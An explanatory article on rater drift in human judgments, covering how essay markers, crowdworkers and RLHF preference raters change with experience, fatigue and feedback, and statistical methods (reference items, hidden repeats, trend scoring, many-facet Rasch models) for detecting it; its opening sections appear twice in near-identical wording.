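# How raters' judgments change with experience, fatigue and feedback

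## What is rater drift, and what can change in a rater?

Rater drift is a systematic change over time in how one person judges the same kind of item. For example, a rater who compares chatbot answers might, in her first week, see two correct answers to a question about descaling a kettle. One is three sentences long, and the other fills a page, with headings and a safety warning. She picks the long one. In her tenth week she sees the same pair again, doesn't recognize it, and picks the short one.

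The rater may have reversed her choice because she has read so many padded answers that padding now annoys her. She may understand the guidelines better, or a reviewer may have told her that she gives too much credit for length. She may have been tired late on a Friday. Or she may not have changed at all, and would have wavered over this pair in any week. The explanation matters to anyone who uses her choices, but one reversal isn't enough evidence to identify it.

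Here, a "rater" is anyone who labels, scores or compares items, including crowdworkers, examiners who mark essays and clinicians who score symptoms. Most of the research on how raters distort scores comes from essay marking, as *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* notes, and so does much of the vocabulary.

### From a rater's choice to a reward model

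A labeler attaches a judgment to an item so that someone else can use it. The labeler may mark a post as offensive or harmless, score an essay from 1 to 6, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. AI developers often buy this work from outside firms. Anthropic writes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

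Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how such a purchase usually runs. The developer and the vendor agree on instructions, which can be long and full of corner cases. The vendor's workforce then delivers comparisons in weekly batches. A typical contract might last six weeks, and the first weeks go mostly to calibration, which is the training and feedback meant to bring raters to a common standard.

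Developers use the comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that raters prefer. Lambert describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow users' requests, then collects human preferences and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a rater would prefer. Finally, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

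A rater repeats one small task. She sees a prompt and two responses and marks a point on a scale that runs, for example, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response she preferred. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. For each pair, training raises the chosen response's number relative to the rejected one's. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score responses that no rater has read.

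A standard reward model takes the prompt and the response as input, but not the rater's name, the date or the number of pairs she had already judged that day. If both kettle judgments are in the training data, they count as two equal votes on the same question.

AI models now supply part of this feedback, but Lambert writes that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so the steadiness of human raters still matters to developers.

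### What changes: the bar, the scatter, the weights and the habits

Severity is how strictly a rater scores. A severe examiner gives a 3 to an essay that a lenient one would give a 4, and an examiner who becomes more severe over the marking season might give an essay of that kind a 4 at the start and a 3 at the end. The standard statistical models of exam scoring put severity on the same scale as the examinee's ability and subtract it, so a rise in severity affects the score just as an equal fall in ability would. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, calls changes in severity "rater severity drift" and treats them as one component of rater drift.

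A single standard may not be enough to describe how strict a rater is. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which deals with people who review recordings of an AI agent at work, notes that a reviewer can be stricter on the graded parts of a rubric while being more lenient about flagging a deal-breaker. Saying only that such a reviewer "has become stricter" would be an incomplete description.

Random error is scatter in a rater's judgments that has no consistent direction. An examiner who would on average give an essay a 4 might give it a 3 on one occasion and a 5 on another. If he stops reading essays to the end, his scores may scatter more while their average stays the same, which makes each score less informative. A single error of this kind isn't drift, but a steady rise in the rate of errors is harder to classify. Some researchers count it as drift. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT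 in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007), a report on the examiners who mark an American school examination, defines drift as change over time in severity, in accuracy or in the use of individual scale categories.

Criterion weights are how much each quality of an item counts in the rater's judgment. They can change without any visible change in severity. In an invented example, response A earns 5 for accuracy and 2 for tone, and response B earns 3 for accuracy and 5 for tone. A rater who gives accuracy 70 percent of the weight and tone 30 percent scores A at 4.1 and B at 3.6. Ten weeks later she weights the two equally and scores A at 3.5 and B at 4.0. She now prefers B, but her average score for the pair has fallen only from 3.85 to 3.75, so checking her averages for growing harshness would reveal almost nothing.

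The last kind of change is in habits that have little to do with the merits of the item. A rater in doubt may click the response on the left. A moderator who has just marked nine posts as harmless may mark the tenth as harmless too, after barely looking at it. Lambert mentions a bias in preference data towards whichever response begins better, and a hurried rater could come to judge by the opening lines alone. On a scoring scale, a rater may come to prefer the middle scores, which are unlikely to draw complaints. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, treat changes in how a rater uses the categories of a scale as a separate type of drift from changes in accuracy.

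The kettle reversal fits most of these descriptions. The rater may now give brevity more weight, she may have clicked carelessly, or she may have developed a habit of choosing whichever answer takes less time to read. The exception is severity, because she never had to say whether either answer was good enough.

### Three time scales

The fastest changes happen from one item to the next, over seconds or minutes, and may be caused by what the rater has just seen. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* distinguishes contrast effects, where a weak essay makes the next one look better than it is, from assimilation effects, where a weak essay lowers the next score. Some statistical models now include this kind of influence. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a rater's severity towards one person can depend on the level of the person just before, with a separate strength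 and direction for each rater.

Raters can also change within a session, meaning one continuous stretch of rating work, and fatigue is the most obvious possible cause. *An exploration of automated narrative analysis via machine learning* treats fatigue as separate from drift. In that account, a tired scorer makes mistakes because she loses focus, while a drifting scorer's understanding of a concept has changed, so her scores become more lenient or more severe. The distinction is useful, but I don't expect it to hold everywhere, since a tired rater may also fall back on a shortcut that always shifts her scores in the same direction.

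## What is rater drift, and what can change in a rater?

Rater drift is a systematic change over time in how one person judges the same kind of item. Suppose a rater's job is to compare chatbot answers. In her first week, she sees two correct answers to a question about descaling a kettle. One is three sentences long, and the other runs to a page, with headings and a safety warning. She picks the long one. In her tenth week, she sees the same pair again without recognizing it and picks the short one.

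She may have read so many padded answers that padding now annoys her. She may understand the guidelines better, or a reviewer may have told her that she gives too much credit for length. She may have been tired at the end of the week. Or she may not have changed at all, and would have wavered over this pair in any week. These explanations have different implications for anyone who uses her choices, and we can't tell from one reversed choice which of them apply.

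A rater here is anyone who labels, scores or compares items, such as a crowdworker, an examiner marking essays or a clinician scoring symptoms. Most work on how raters distort scores comes from essay marking, as *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* points out, and so does much of the vocabulary.

### From a rater's choice to a reward model

Labeling work means recording a judgment about an item for someone else to use. A labeler may mark a post as offensive or harmless, score an essay from 1 to 6, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. AI developers often buy this work from outside firms. Anthropic writes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

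*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, describes how such a purchase usually works. The developer and the vendor agree on instructions, which can be intricate and full of corner cases. The vendor's workforce then delivers comparisons in weekly batches. A typical contract might last six weeks, and the first weeks include further calibration, the training and feedback that bring raters to a common standard.

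Developers use the comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that raters prefer. Lambert describes three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow users' requests. Next, the developer collects human preferences and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a rater would prefer. Finally, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

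The rater's task is small and repetitive. She reads a prompt and two responses, then marks a point on a scale that runs, for example, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Developers often keep only which response she preferred and discard by how much. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. For each pair, training raises the chosen response's number relative to the rejected one's. After enough pairs, the reward model can score responses that no rater has read.

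A standard reward model takes the prompt and the response as input, but not the rater's name, the date or the number of pairs she had already judged that day. If both kettle judgments are in the training data, they are weighted equally.

AI models now supply part of this feedback, but Lambert writes that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so how consistently human raters judge still matters to the people who build these systems.

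### What changes: the bar, the scatter, the weights and the habits

Severity is how strictly a rater scores. A severe examiner gives a 3 to an essay that a lenient one would give a 4. An examiner whose severity rises over the marking season gives that kind of essay a 4 at the start and a 3 at the end. The standard statistical models of exam scoring put severity on the same scale as the examinee's ability and subtract it from that ability, so a rise in severity affects the score just as an equal fall in ability would. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, calls changes in severity "rater severity drift" and counts them as one component of rater drift.

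A single measure of strictness may not be enough to describe a rater. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which deals with people who review recordings of an AI agent at work, notes that a reviewer can be stricter on the graded parts of a rubric and more lenient about flagging a deal-breaker. Saying only that such a reviewer has become stricter would leave out the leniency about deal-breakers.

Random error is the scatter in a rater's judgments that has no direction. An examiner who would give an essay a 4 on average might give it a 3 on one occasion and a 5 on another. If he stops reading essays to the end, the scatter may grow while his average stays the same, and each score then carries less information. A single slip isn't drift. A steady rise in the rate of slips is harder to classify, but some researchers include it. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature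 and Composition* (2007), a report on the examiners who mark an American examination, defines drift as change over time in severity, accuracy or the use of individual scale categories.

Criterion weights are how much each quality of an item counts in the rater's judgment. They can change while the rater's average scores, which would reveal growing harshness, barely move. Suppose response A earns 5 for accuracy and 2 for tone, and response B earns 3 for accuracy and 5 for tone. A rater who gives accuracy 70 percent of the weight scores A at 4.1 and B at 3.6. Ten weeks later she weights the two qualities equally and scores A at 3.5 and B at 4.0. She now prefers B, but her average score for the pair has only fallen from 3.85 to 3.75.

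Raters also have habits that have little to do with the merits of the item, and these can grow or fade. For example, a rater in doubt may click the first response, and a moderator who has just marked nine posts as harmless may mark the tenth as harmless after half a glance. Lambert mentions a bias in preference data that gives too much weight to the beginning of a response, and a hurried rater might come to judge by the opening lines alone. Raters using a scoring scale may retreat to the middle, where scores are unlikely to draw complaints. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) treats change in how a rater uses the categories of a scale as a type of drift separate from change in accuracy.

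The kettle reversal fits several of these descriptions. The rater may now give brevity more weight, may have clicked carelessly, or may have got into the habit of choosing whichever answer is quicker to read.

### Three time scales

On the shortest timescale, a rater's judgments change from one item to the next, over seconds or minutes, and the proposed cause is whatever the rater has just seen. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes two such changes: a contrast effect, in which a weak essay makes the next one look better than it is, and an assimilation effect, in which a weak essay lowers the next one's score. Some statistical models include this influence. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lets a rater's severity towards one person depend on the level of the person just before, with a separate strength and direction for each rater.

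Raters can also change within a session, meaning one continuous stretch of rating work, and fatigue is the most obvious likely cause. *An exploration of automated narrative analysis via machine learning* distinguishes fatigue from drift. A tired scorer makes mistakes because she loses focus, while a drifting scorer becomes more lenient or more severe because her understanding of a concept has changed. The distinction is useful but probably won't hold in every case, since a tired rater may also fall back on a shortcut that consistently biases her scores in one direction. Practice counteracts fatigue early in a new task, and Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, list both among the changes an analyst should look for. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that in some labeling jobs a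 run of prompts about abuse or self-harm may shift what a rater rewards, for instance towards responses that offer immediate comfort, but they present no data from raters to test this.

The longest scale is tenure, which is how long a rater has worked on a task. It can be measured in calendar time or in items rated. Two raters who both started in March have the same tenure in calendar time, but if one does forty comparisons a week and the other does a thousand, their tenure in items is very different. The unit matters because the proposed causes of change depend on different things. Learning from practice should follow the number of items, feedback depends on when quality reviewers give it, and opinions in the wider world change over calendar time whether or not the rater is working. Lambert lists how repetitive labeling shifts a person's own preferences as an open question in the field,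 and this would also be a tenure effect.

These timescales overlap in practice. If a rater tires every afternoon and recovers every night, her ratings change over the day but not from month to month. Comparing her ratings from Monday morning in week one with those from Friday afternoon in week ten would make this daily change look like a long-term trend.

### What drift is not

Random inconsistency can produce the kettle reversal without any change in the rater. Suppose that in any week she has a 60 percent chance of picking the long answer. If her two choices are independent, the chance that they differ is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 percent. Drift is a change in the underlying probability, say from 60 percent to 30 percent. Over many labels, errors in both directions tend to cancel, but a shift in one direction does not.

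Raters can disagree without drifting. One examiner may be harsher than another for twenty years while neither changes. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid to sort cases by whether annotators agree with each other and whether each agrees with his or her own earlier labels. Where annotators differ but each stays consistent, they probably hold different views. Where both kinds of agreement are low, the item may be ambiguous or the work poor. Annotators might also agree with each other at any given time but not match their own past labels. Abercrombie and colleagues expect few such cases, but they allow for systematic errors and for shifts in values across a whole population, and cite #MeToo as an event that might cause such a shift. The grid is more a way to sort possibilities than a proven instrument, since their own small experiment failed to confirm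 that it separates subjective items from ambiguous ones.

A rater can also change her mind for a reason. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) allows for this when it classifies cases in which one annotator scored identical content differently. Its categories include genuine preferences, as well as non-attitudes (roughly, answers from people with no settled view), preferences that people construct on the spot, and artifacts of the measurement.

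Raters sometimes change their severity deliberately. In the American National Turfgrass Evaluation Program, raters score plots of grass from 1 to 9. *A latent scale model to minimize subjectivity* reports that some experienced raters adjust their severity to credit varieties that do well under harsh conditions. Their scores then look more lenient. This leniency is an error if the score should compare every plot with the best possible lawn, but it is appropriate if the score should compare the plot with what the weather allowed.

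A change can also be an improvement. The kettle rater may have learned after several hundred comparisons that long answers often bury the one step that matters. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares each annotator's labels for the same texts before and after the main work to see whether the annotator became more competent. If the later judgment is better, a manager who held the rater to her week-one standard would make the data worse. Buyers of preference data seem to expect such improvement. Lambert says that teams should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones, though unsettled instructions could explain that as well as inexperienced raters could.

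A change in a rater's judgments is an error only relative to a standard outside the rater, such as the guidelines or an agreed answer, and for matters of taste there may be none. Even an improvement causes problems in a dataset that combines labels from before and after the change, because the old and new labels push the reward model in different directions.

### The assumption of a constant standard

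Most preference datasets are used in training as if each rater's standard were constant. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this the stable target assumption. It holds that, for a given prompt, one response has a fixed probability of beating another, and every label is a noisy measurement of that probability. Exam researchers long made a similar simplification. Uto writes that the usual scoring models treat each rater's severity as fixed, even though it often changes when people mark for hours or days. Language researchers mostly leave the assumption unstated. Abercrombie and colleagues observe that by not measuring whether annotators agree with themselves, researchers in effect assume that agreement is perfect.

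Specialists know about the problem. Lambert writes that human preferences "constantly drift" and that the standard approach treats successive labels as independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists "annotator drift" in its table of common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

The available datasets lack many of the records an audit needs. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they often include timestamps but don't reliably include rater IDs, and they usually omit time on task, breaks and workload. Without rater IDs, an auditor can't tell that the votes for the long and short kettle answers, made nine weeks apart, came from the same person.

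## How can a change in the rater be separated from a change in the items or the pool?

Suppose an auditor finds that raters picked the longer of two chatbot answers 60 percent of the time in March and 45 percent of the time in May. The raters may have come to value length less, but other changes could also explain the drop. The developer may have started sending answers from a newer model whose long answers are worse, and raters with an unchanged standard would then choose them less often. The guidelines may have changed in April, or the raters who liked long answers may have quit.

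Guidelines often change midway through a project. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes how managers and annotators give each other feedback that then goes into the guidelines. It also warns that annotators are often unsure at the beginning, so their early labels may not match their later ones. Guideline changes and this early uncertainty both tend to occur in the first weeks, so a shift in a weekly average could come from either or both.

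### When the workforce changes

Suppose 100 raters each label the same number of items. Sixty of them are right 90 percent of the time and forty are right 70 percent of the time, so the average is 82 percent. If 30 of the weaker raters leave, the average for the remaining 70 is (60 × 90 + 10 × 70) / 70, or about 87 percent. The average has risen by about five points even though no individual rater has become more accurate.

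An analyst can catch this by recomputing the earlier average for only the 70 raters who stayed, which also comes to 87 percent. This shows that the stayers didn't change, but it doesn't show how the leavers were changing. If the raters who tire most are the ones who quit, a study of the stayers will underestimate fatigue.

Managers often remove workers from the pool on purpose. *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018) describes a project to label abstracts of medical trials. The researchers blocked workers who clearly weren't following instructions and recruited the best ones for more work at higher pay. They also started with the least technical labels and moved on to harder ones only after narrowing the pool. Because the pool improved while the work got harder, average accuracy could have risen or fallen even if no individual worker changed.

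Selection also complicates comparisons between experienced and inexperienced raters. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 145 crowdworkers marked disease names, and those who completed more tasks did slightly better. The average F score, which measures accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.764 for all workers and 0.767 for those who had processed more than ten abstracts. The workers who did more tasks may have learned from practice, or the better workers may have chosen to stay.

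New recruits can also differ from old ones. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, trained crowdworkers to judge whether a news interviewer was paraphrasing a guest. For one set of 100 exchanges, they trained people on several days in June 2023. Those who came later took longer to complete the training and passed fewer of its quality checks. The researchers couldn't explain this, and for later parts of the study they recruited everyone at once.

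All these people were new to the task, so tenure can't explain the decline. It is a cohort effect, a difference between groups that started at different times. Perhaps the keenest crowdworkers take up new tasks first. If a project with such recruits ran for months, the first cohort would look better than the newcomers throughout, and a manager could easily mistake that for a benefit of experience.

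A change of workforce doesn't always change the labels, though. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites an experiment by Scholman and Demberg (2017), who gave the same passages to a new group of ten annotators. The new group chose almost exactly the same linking words (such as "because" or "however") as the first group. Individual quirks tend to average out with ten people per passage, but less so in preference datasets with only one or two raters per pair.

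### Why tenure, date and cohort can't all be estimated

No amount of data lets an analyst separate the straight-line effects of tenure, calendar date and each rater's start date, because a rater's tenure, measured in calendar time, is the current date minus her start date.

Suppose a model predicts accuracy as b × tenure + c × date + s × start date, plus a constant. For any number k, replacing b with b + k, c with c − k, and s with s + k changes the prediction by k × (tenure − date + start date). This is always zero, because tenure is date minus start date, so infinitely many sets of effects fit the data equally well.

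For example, suppose every rater becomes one percentage point more accurate with each week on the job. Raters could be learning at that rate while nothing else changes. It could also be that raters learn nothing, the items get easier by a point a week, and each week's recruits are a point less accurate than the previous week's. Both explanations predict the same accuracy for every rater in every week.

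If all raters start on the same day, tenure and date can't be separated. Staggered starts let the analyst compare a newcomer with a veteran who is rating the same items in the same week under the same guidelines, so neither the items nor the date can explain a gap between them. But the veteran may come from a better cohort, and the weaker members of that cohort may have left.

A manager could deal with the first problem by recruiting all the raters at once and assigning their start dates at random, which would make the cohorts alike on average. Attrition would still be a problem, because the veterans would include only the raters who had stayed.

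Staggered starts are most useful for changes that don't follow a straight line. If every cohort improves sharply in its first two days, whatever the month, learning is a much better explanation than the calendar date. If all cohorts shift in the week of a guideline revision, the revision is the likely cause. A slow, steady trend is much harder to attribute, which is a problem for research on long-serving examiners.

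Measuring tenure by the number of items rated breaks the exact identity, because raters work at different speeds. But fast raters may differ from slow ones in other ways, so the analyst would have to measure those differences or assume there are none.

### Random order and reference items

If all the items exist at the start, the simplest protection is to shuffle them. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing. They found the phrase about seven times as frequent in 2026 papers as in 2019 ones. Two of the researchers, A1 and A2, each read 1,000 uses of it without knowing which papers they came from, and marked whether each annoyed them.

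The annotators worked in two batches, and each saw the items of a batch in a different random order. Within a batch, the early items therefore differ from the late ones only by chance, so a trend in the labels must have some other cause. Shuffling also protects the comparison between years that the researchers cared about, because an annotator who becomes more irritable halfway through a batch will be harder on the remaining papers from both years.

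When the developer sends new responses every week, the manager can't shuffle items across the whole contract, but can mix the same few items into each week's work. Exam boards do this with essays that have agreed scores. *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation* (Song, LeBeau and Lee, 2021) calls this validity scoring and lists it among four standard checks on raters. Two others are back scoring, in which experienced lead raters verify the scores, and double scoring, in which two raters score the same response independently.

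These constant items, called reference items here, can be used to detect a change shared by all raters, which double scoring would miss. If all the raters become more lenient at the same rate, any two of them will agree as well as before, but their scores on the reference items will rise. A newcomer in June and a veteran in March can also be given the same items, so that differences between items don't affect the comparison.

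Reference items have weaknesses too. Raters may recognize them and take more care. Experts agree most easily on clear items, so a reference set may contain few of the borderline cases where a small change of standard would alter the label. Revised guidelines may change the right answer, so that a rater who adapts correctly seems to have become less accurate. If reviewers also use the items to give feedback, measuring raters may change how they judge.

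### Hidden repeats and what retest agreement means

Hidden repeats don't require a known right answer, because they compare a rater's judgment with her own earlier one. In each batch, Zamaraeva and colleagues took 40 items from early in each annotator's order and showed them again later under new identifiers. Annotator A1 gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80 repeated items (76 percent), and A2 did so for 67 (84 percent).

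To see what such figures imply, take a yes/no label with a right answer, and suppose that a rater gets it wrong with probability e on each occasion, independently. Her two answers match if she is right both times, which has probability (1 − e)², or wrong both times, which has probability e². The sum of these is the expected retest agreement:

1 − 2e(1 − e)

If agreement is 80 percent, then e(1 − e) = 0.1, so the error rate e is about 11 percent. The agreement rate understates the rater's accuracy because a mistake on either occasion is enough to make the two ratings differ.

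The equation has a second solution of about 89 percent, because a rater who is nearly always wrong repeats her judgments as reliably as one who is nearly always right. More realistically, a rater may make the same kind of error every time. Someone who always picks the longer answer will have perfect retest agreement, however often the shorter one is better. Retest agreement therefore measures only the errors that vary between occasions.

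The formula also assumes that all items are equally hard. If the rater never errs on half of them, an overall agreement of 80 percent means she errs about 28 percent of the time on the other half, or about 14 percent overall. Memory can raise agreement, because a rater who remembers her first answer may simply repeat it. The formula gives error rates of about 14 percent for A1 and 9 percent for A2, but these are rough estimates because both could also answer "unsure".

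Retest agreement alone can't distinguish drift from random inconsistency. Suppose a rater changes her answer on 20 of 100 repeated items. If ten answers go from yes to no and ten from no to yes, her standard probably hasn't changed, but if all 20 go from no to yes, it almost certainly has. Agreement is 80 percent in both cases, so the analyst has to count the changes in each direction.

Zamaraeva and colleagues counted the changes in each direction and used McNemar's test to check whether one direction outnumbered the other by more than chance would explain. Across the repeats, A1 changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it. A2 changed two to "annoying" and none from it, for a p-value of 0.5, the lowest the exact two-sided test can give with only two changes. A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least six changes, all in the same direction. When a label is as rare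 as "annoying" was here, 80 repeats are too few to rule out a modest drift.

These repeats couldn't have caught a change in a rater's standard between batches, because both showings of an item fell within the same batch. The annotators labeled the batches on different days, and A2 found 5.6 percent of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, while the rate stayed flat within each batch. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have tested directly whether A2's standard had changed in between.

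The jump might be real, since the annotators analyzed the first batch before labeling the second and may have become more alert to the phrase. It could also be chance, since the overall trend in A2's labels had a p-value of 0.07. A1's rate for 2026 papers barely changed between batches, although A1 reported becoming more sensitive to some uses as the work went on.

### Rescoring old work among new

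Exam boards face a larger version of this problem when they reuse a question in a later year, because the new students may be better or worse than the old ones and many of the raters may be new. In trend scoring, the fourth check that Song and colleagues list, the new raters score a sample of the old essays. The essays haven't changed, so the old and new scores should match on average if the standard has stayed the same.

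Analysts usually compare old and new scores by looking at the rate of exact agreement or by using a t-test on the averages. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that both statistics can be badly misleading if the sample contains fixed numbers of essays from each old score level.

Suppose, for example, that the old raters passed 80 percent of essays, and that old and new raters have the same standard and misjudge 10 percent of essays at random. The board draws 50 essays that passed and 50 that failed for the new raters to score. Because failures were uncommon, many of the failed essays were good ones that the old raters had misjudged. The new raters will therefore pass about 45 percent of the essays that failed before and about 89 percent of those that passed. They pass 67 of the 100 essays, where the old raters passed 50, so they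 seem far more lenient.

Weighting the two groups by their real shares, 80 percent and 20 percent, brings the new pass rate back to 80 percent and raises agreement from 72 percent to 82 percent, the value the retest formula gives for an error rate of 10 percent. Donoghue and colleagues find that reweighting corrects the expected value of each statistic but doesn't guarantee that the usual significance tests are valid.

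They add that the problem arises whenever one group of raters, or a scoring engine, scores work and a different group checks a sample of it. A labeling firm would have this problem if a reviewer rechecked equal numbers of posts marked "harmful" and "harmless" when harmful posts were rare.

Trend scoring also compares one panel with another. To learn whether a particular rater has changed, the manager has to give that rater items she has already judged. For the rater who reversed her choice between the two kettle answers, the manager would mix a few dozen pairs from her first week into her tenth week's work, in random order and without telling her.

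### Estimating severity period by period

All these checks take up rating time. If several raters score each essay, a statistician can also estimate changes in severity from the ordinary scores, usually with a many-facet Rasch model. The "facets" are the things that influence a score, such as the examinee and the rater. With a separate severity for each rater in each period, the model for a single essay question is:

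ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = D(θⱼ − βᵣₜ − dₖ)

Here Pₖ is the probability that rater r gives examinee j a score of k in period t, such as an hour, a day or a session, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below. The equation uses the natural logarithm, ln, of their ratio. The examinee's ability is θⱼ, and the rater's severity in that period is βᵣₜ. The step parameter dₖ is the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to k, and D is a scaling constant of 1.7. Each step on the scale has its own equation, and because the probabilities of all the scores add up to 1, the equations together determine every probability.

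For instance, suppose an examinee has an ability of 1, the step between two adjacent scores is 0, and the rater has a severity of 0. When choosing between those scores, the rater gives the higher one about 85 percent of the time. If her severity rises to 0.5, she gives it about 70 percent of the time.

A simpler version of the model has one severity for each rater and one adjustment for each period that all raters share. It can show that the panel as a whole was harsher on Thursday. But if one rater became harsher while another became more lenient by the same amount, the shared adjustment would not reflect either change.

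The model can separate raters' severity from students' ability only when there is enough overlap in who marks which essays and when. If all the raters mark one group of students on Monday and a different group on Tuesday, lower scores on Tuesday could mean that the raters became harsher or that Tuesday's students were weaker. The ambiguity goes away if all the raters mark the same essays, each in a different random order, because some will mark on Monday what others mark on Tuesday.

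Myford and Wolfe used a Rasch approach to analyze scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English Literature. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly during scoring, and others changed how they used the scale's categories. A single severity figure per period wouldn't describe either change well.

A practical difficulty is that each rater may mark only a few dozen essays in a period, so the estimates are noisy and a steady rater can seem to lurch from day to day. Earlier models treated a rater's severity on Tuesday as unrelated to her severity on Monday. Uto instead assumed that each period's severity depends on the last:

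βᵣₜ ~ N(βᵣ₍ₜ₋₁₎, σᵣ)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from", and N is a normal distribution whose mean is the same rater's severity in the previous period, βᵣ₍ₜ₋₁₎. Its standard deviation, σᵣ, measures how much that rater's severity tends to change between periods. The first period's severity is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each rater also has her own step parameters, so that a tendency to choose the middle of the scale isn't counted as severity.

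The values of σᵣ also need a starting assumption, or prior. Uto used a log-normal distribution, which allows only positive values, with a default under which half of raters would have a σᵣ below about 0.14. The choice of prior matters when data are sparse. In his simulations, a prior that strongly favored small movements shrank the estimates of real drift, and one that allowed large movements too easily made steady raters look unstable.

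To test the method, Uto simulated scores from 5 or 10 raters over 3 or 5 periods, with about 40 percent of the raters drifting strongly. When every rater scored every examinee, linking the periods reduced the typical error (root mean square error) in estimated severity from 0.244 to 0.165, but the error in estimated examinee ability only from 0.329 to 0.322. With only two raters per examinee, which is closer to normal practice, the error in severity fell from 0.401 to 0.277. This makes the method much more useful for monitoring raters than for correcting grades. However, the simulated raters drifted exactly as the model assumes, which real raters may not.

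Uto then had ten raters score the same 134 student essays over four days. Each rater scored a quarter of the essays each day, in a different random order. Five more raters scored the essays but were instructed to follow unusual patterns. One became harsher each day, one became more lenient, one alternated, and two favored particular scores. The model recovered all of these patterns. For the rater told to become harsher, estimated severity rose from −1.19 on the first day to 0.32 on the fourth.

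Most of the ten ordinary raters had little or no drift over the four days. The clearest exception was Rater 4, whose severity went from −0.58 to −0.94, then to −0.56 and −0.36. This rater's σᵣ was 0.37, slightly higher than the 0.33 of the rater who had followed instructions to become steadily more lenient. Yet Rater 4's severity ended only 0.22 from where it started, while the instructed rater's moved by 0.76. A high σᵣ can come from day-to-day fluctuation as well as from a lasting shift, so a manager looking for lasting shifts should also check each day's severity estimates.

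## What do raters learn in their first hours on a task?

A rater has the most to learn in her first hour. She learns to use the software, works out what the categories mean, finds out what range of items to expect, and picks up shortcuts. Severity estimates that cover a whole day can't show what happens in that hour.

Some projects teach the software and the categories separately. The Global Terrorism Database gives new annotators one presentation on the interface and another on the codebook and the rules for including events, according to *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025). Newcomers don't have to know every detail of the codebook at the start, so they presumably learn some of it on the job. Interface skills can save time without affecting judgment. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends teaching annotators keyboard shortcuts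 to lower the average time per annotation.

A rater learns the range of items mostly by seeing them. The kettle rater may have picked the page-long answer in week one because its headings and safety warning looked unusually thorough. After fifty pairs, she would know that many chatbot answers have both. Someone new to scoring essays may avoid the highest and lowest scores until she has seen how good and how bad the essays get.

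Raters also find cues that let them decide faster. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, people labeled manipulation techniques in AI-written dialogues aimed at teenagers, and one annotator noticed that recurring patterns, such as repeated brand names, made classification easier. Such a cue fails when a dialogue mentions a brand without any manipulative intent.

The table shows how each kind of learning would probably affect the data. These are expectations, not measurements.

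| What the rater learns | Time per item | Accuracy | Spread of scores | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interface | Falls | Rises slightly, with fewer misclicks | No change | Rises slightly |
| The meaning of the categories | Falls, as she consults the guidelines less | Rises | Could widen or narrow | Low between early and late labels, higher between two late ones |
| The range of items | Little change | Rises if the scale has agreed reference points | Widens if she had been avoiding extreme scores | Low between early and late labels, higher between two late ones |
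| Shortcuts | Falls | Falls on items where the cue misleads | Often narrows | Rises, because a simple rule is easy to repeat |

Time falls in three of the four rows, so a drop in labeling time doesn't reveal what a rater has learned.

### The first tweets and the later ones

In *Analyzing Crowd Workers’ Learning Behavior to Obtain More Reliable Labels*, Räbiger (2018) timed 44 students in Germany and Turkey as they labeled tweets about the first Trump–Clinton debate of 2016. The students decided whether each tweet was relevant, then whether it was factual, and then whether a non-factual tweet was positive or negative. Most labeled either 50 or 150 tweets in one sitting, in random order.

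Students' labeling time fell steeply and then leveled off, after about 20 tweets for those who had 50 to label and about 40 for those who had 150. Räbiger also compared the first and second halves of each phase. The variance between halves (in the logarithm of labeling time) was 1.84 during the early phase and 0.07 after it at the Turkish site, and 0.65 and 0.04 at the German site.

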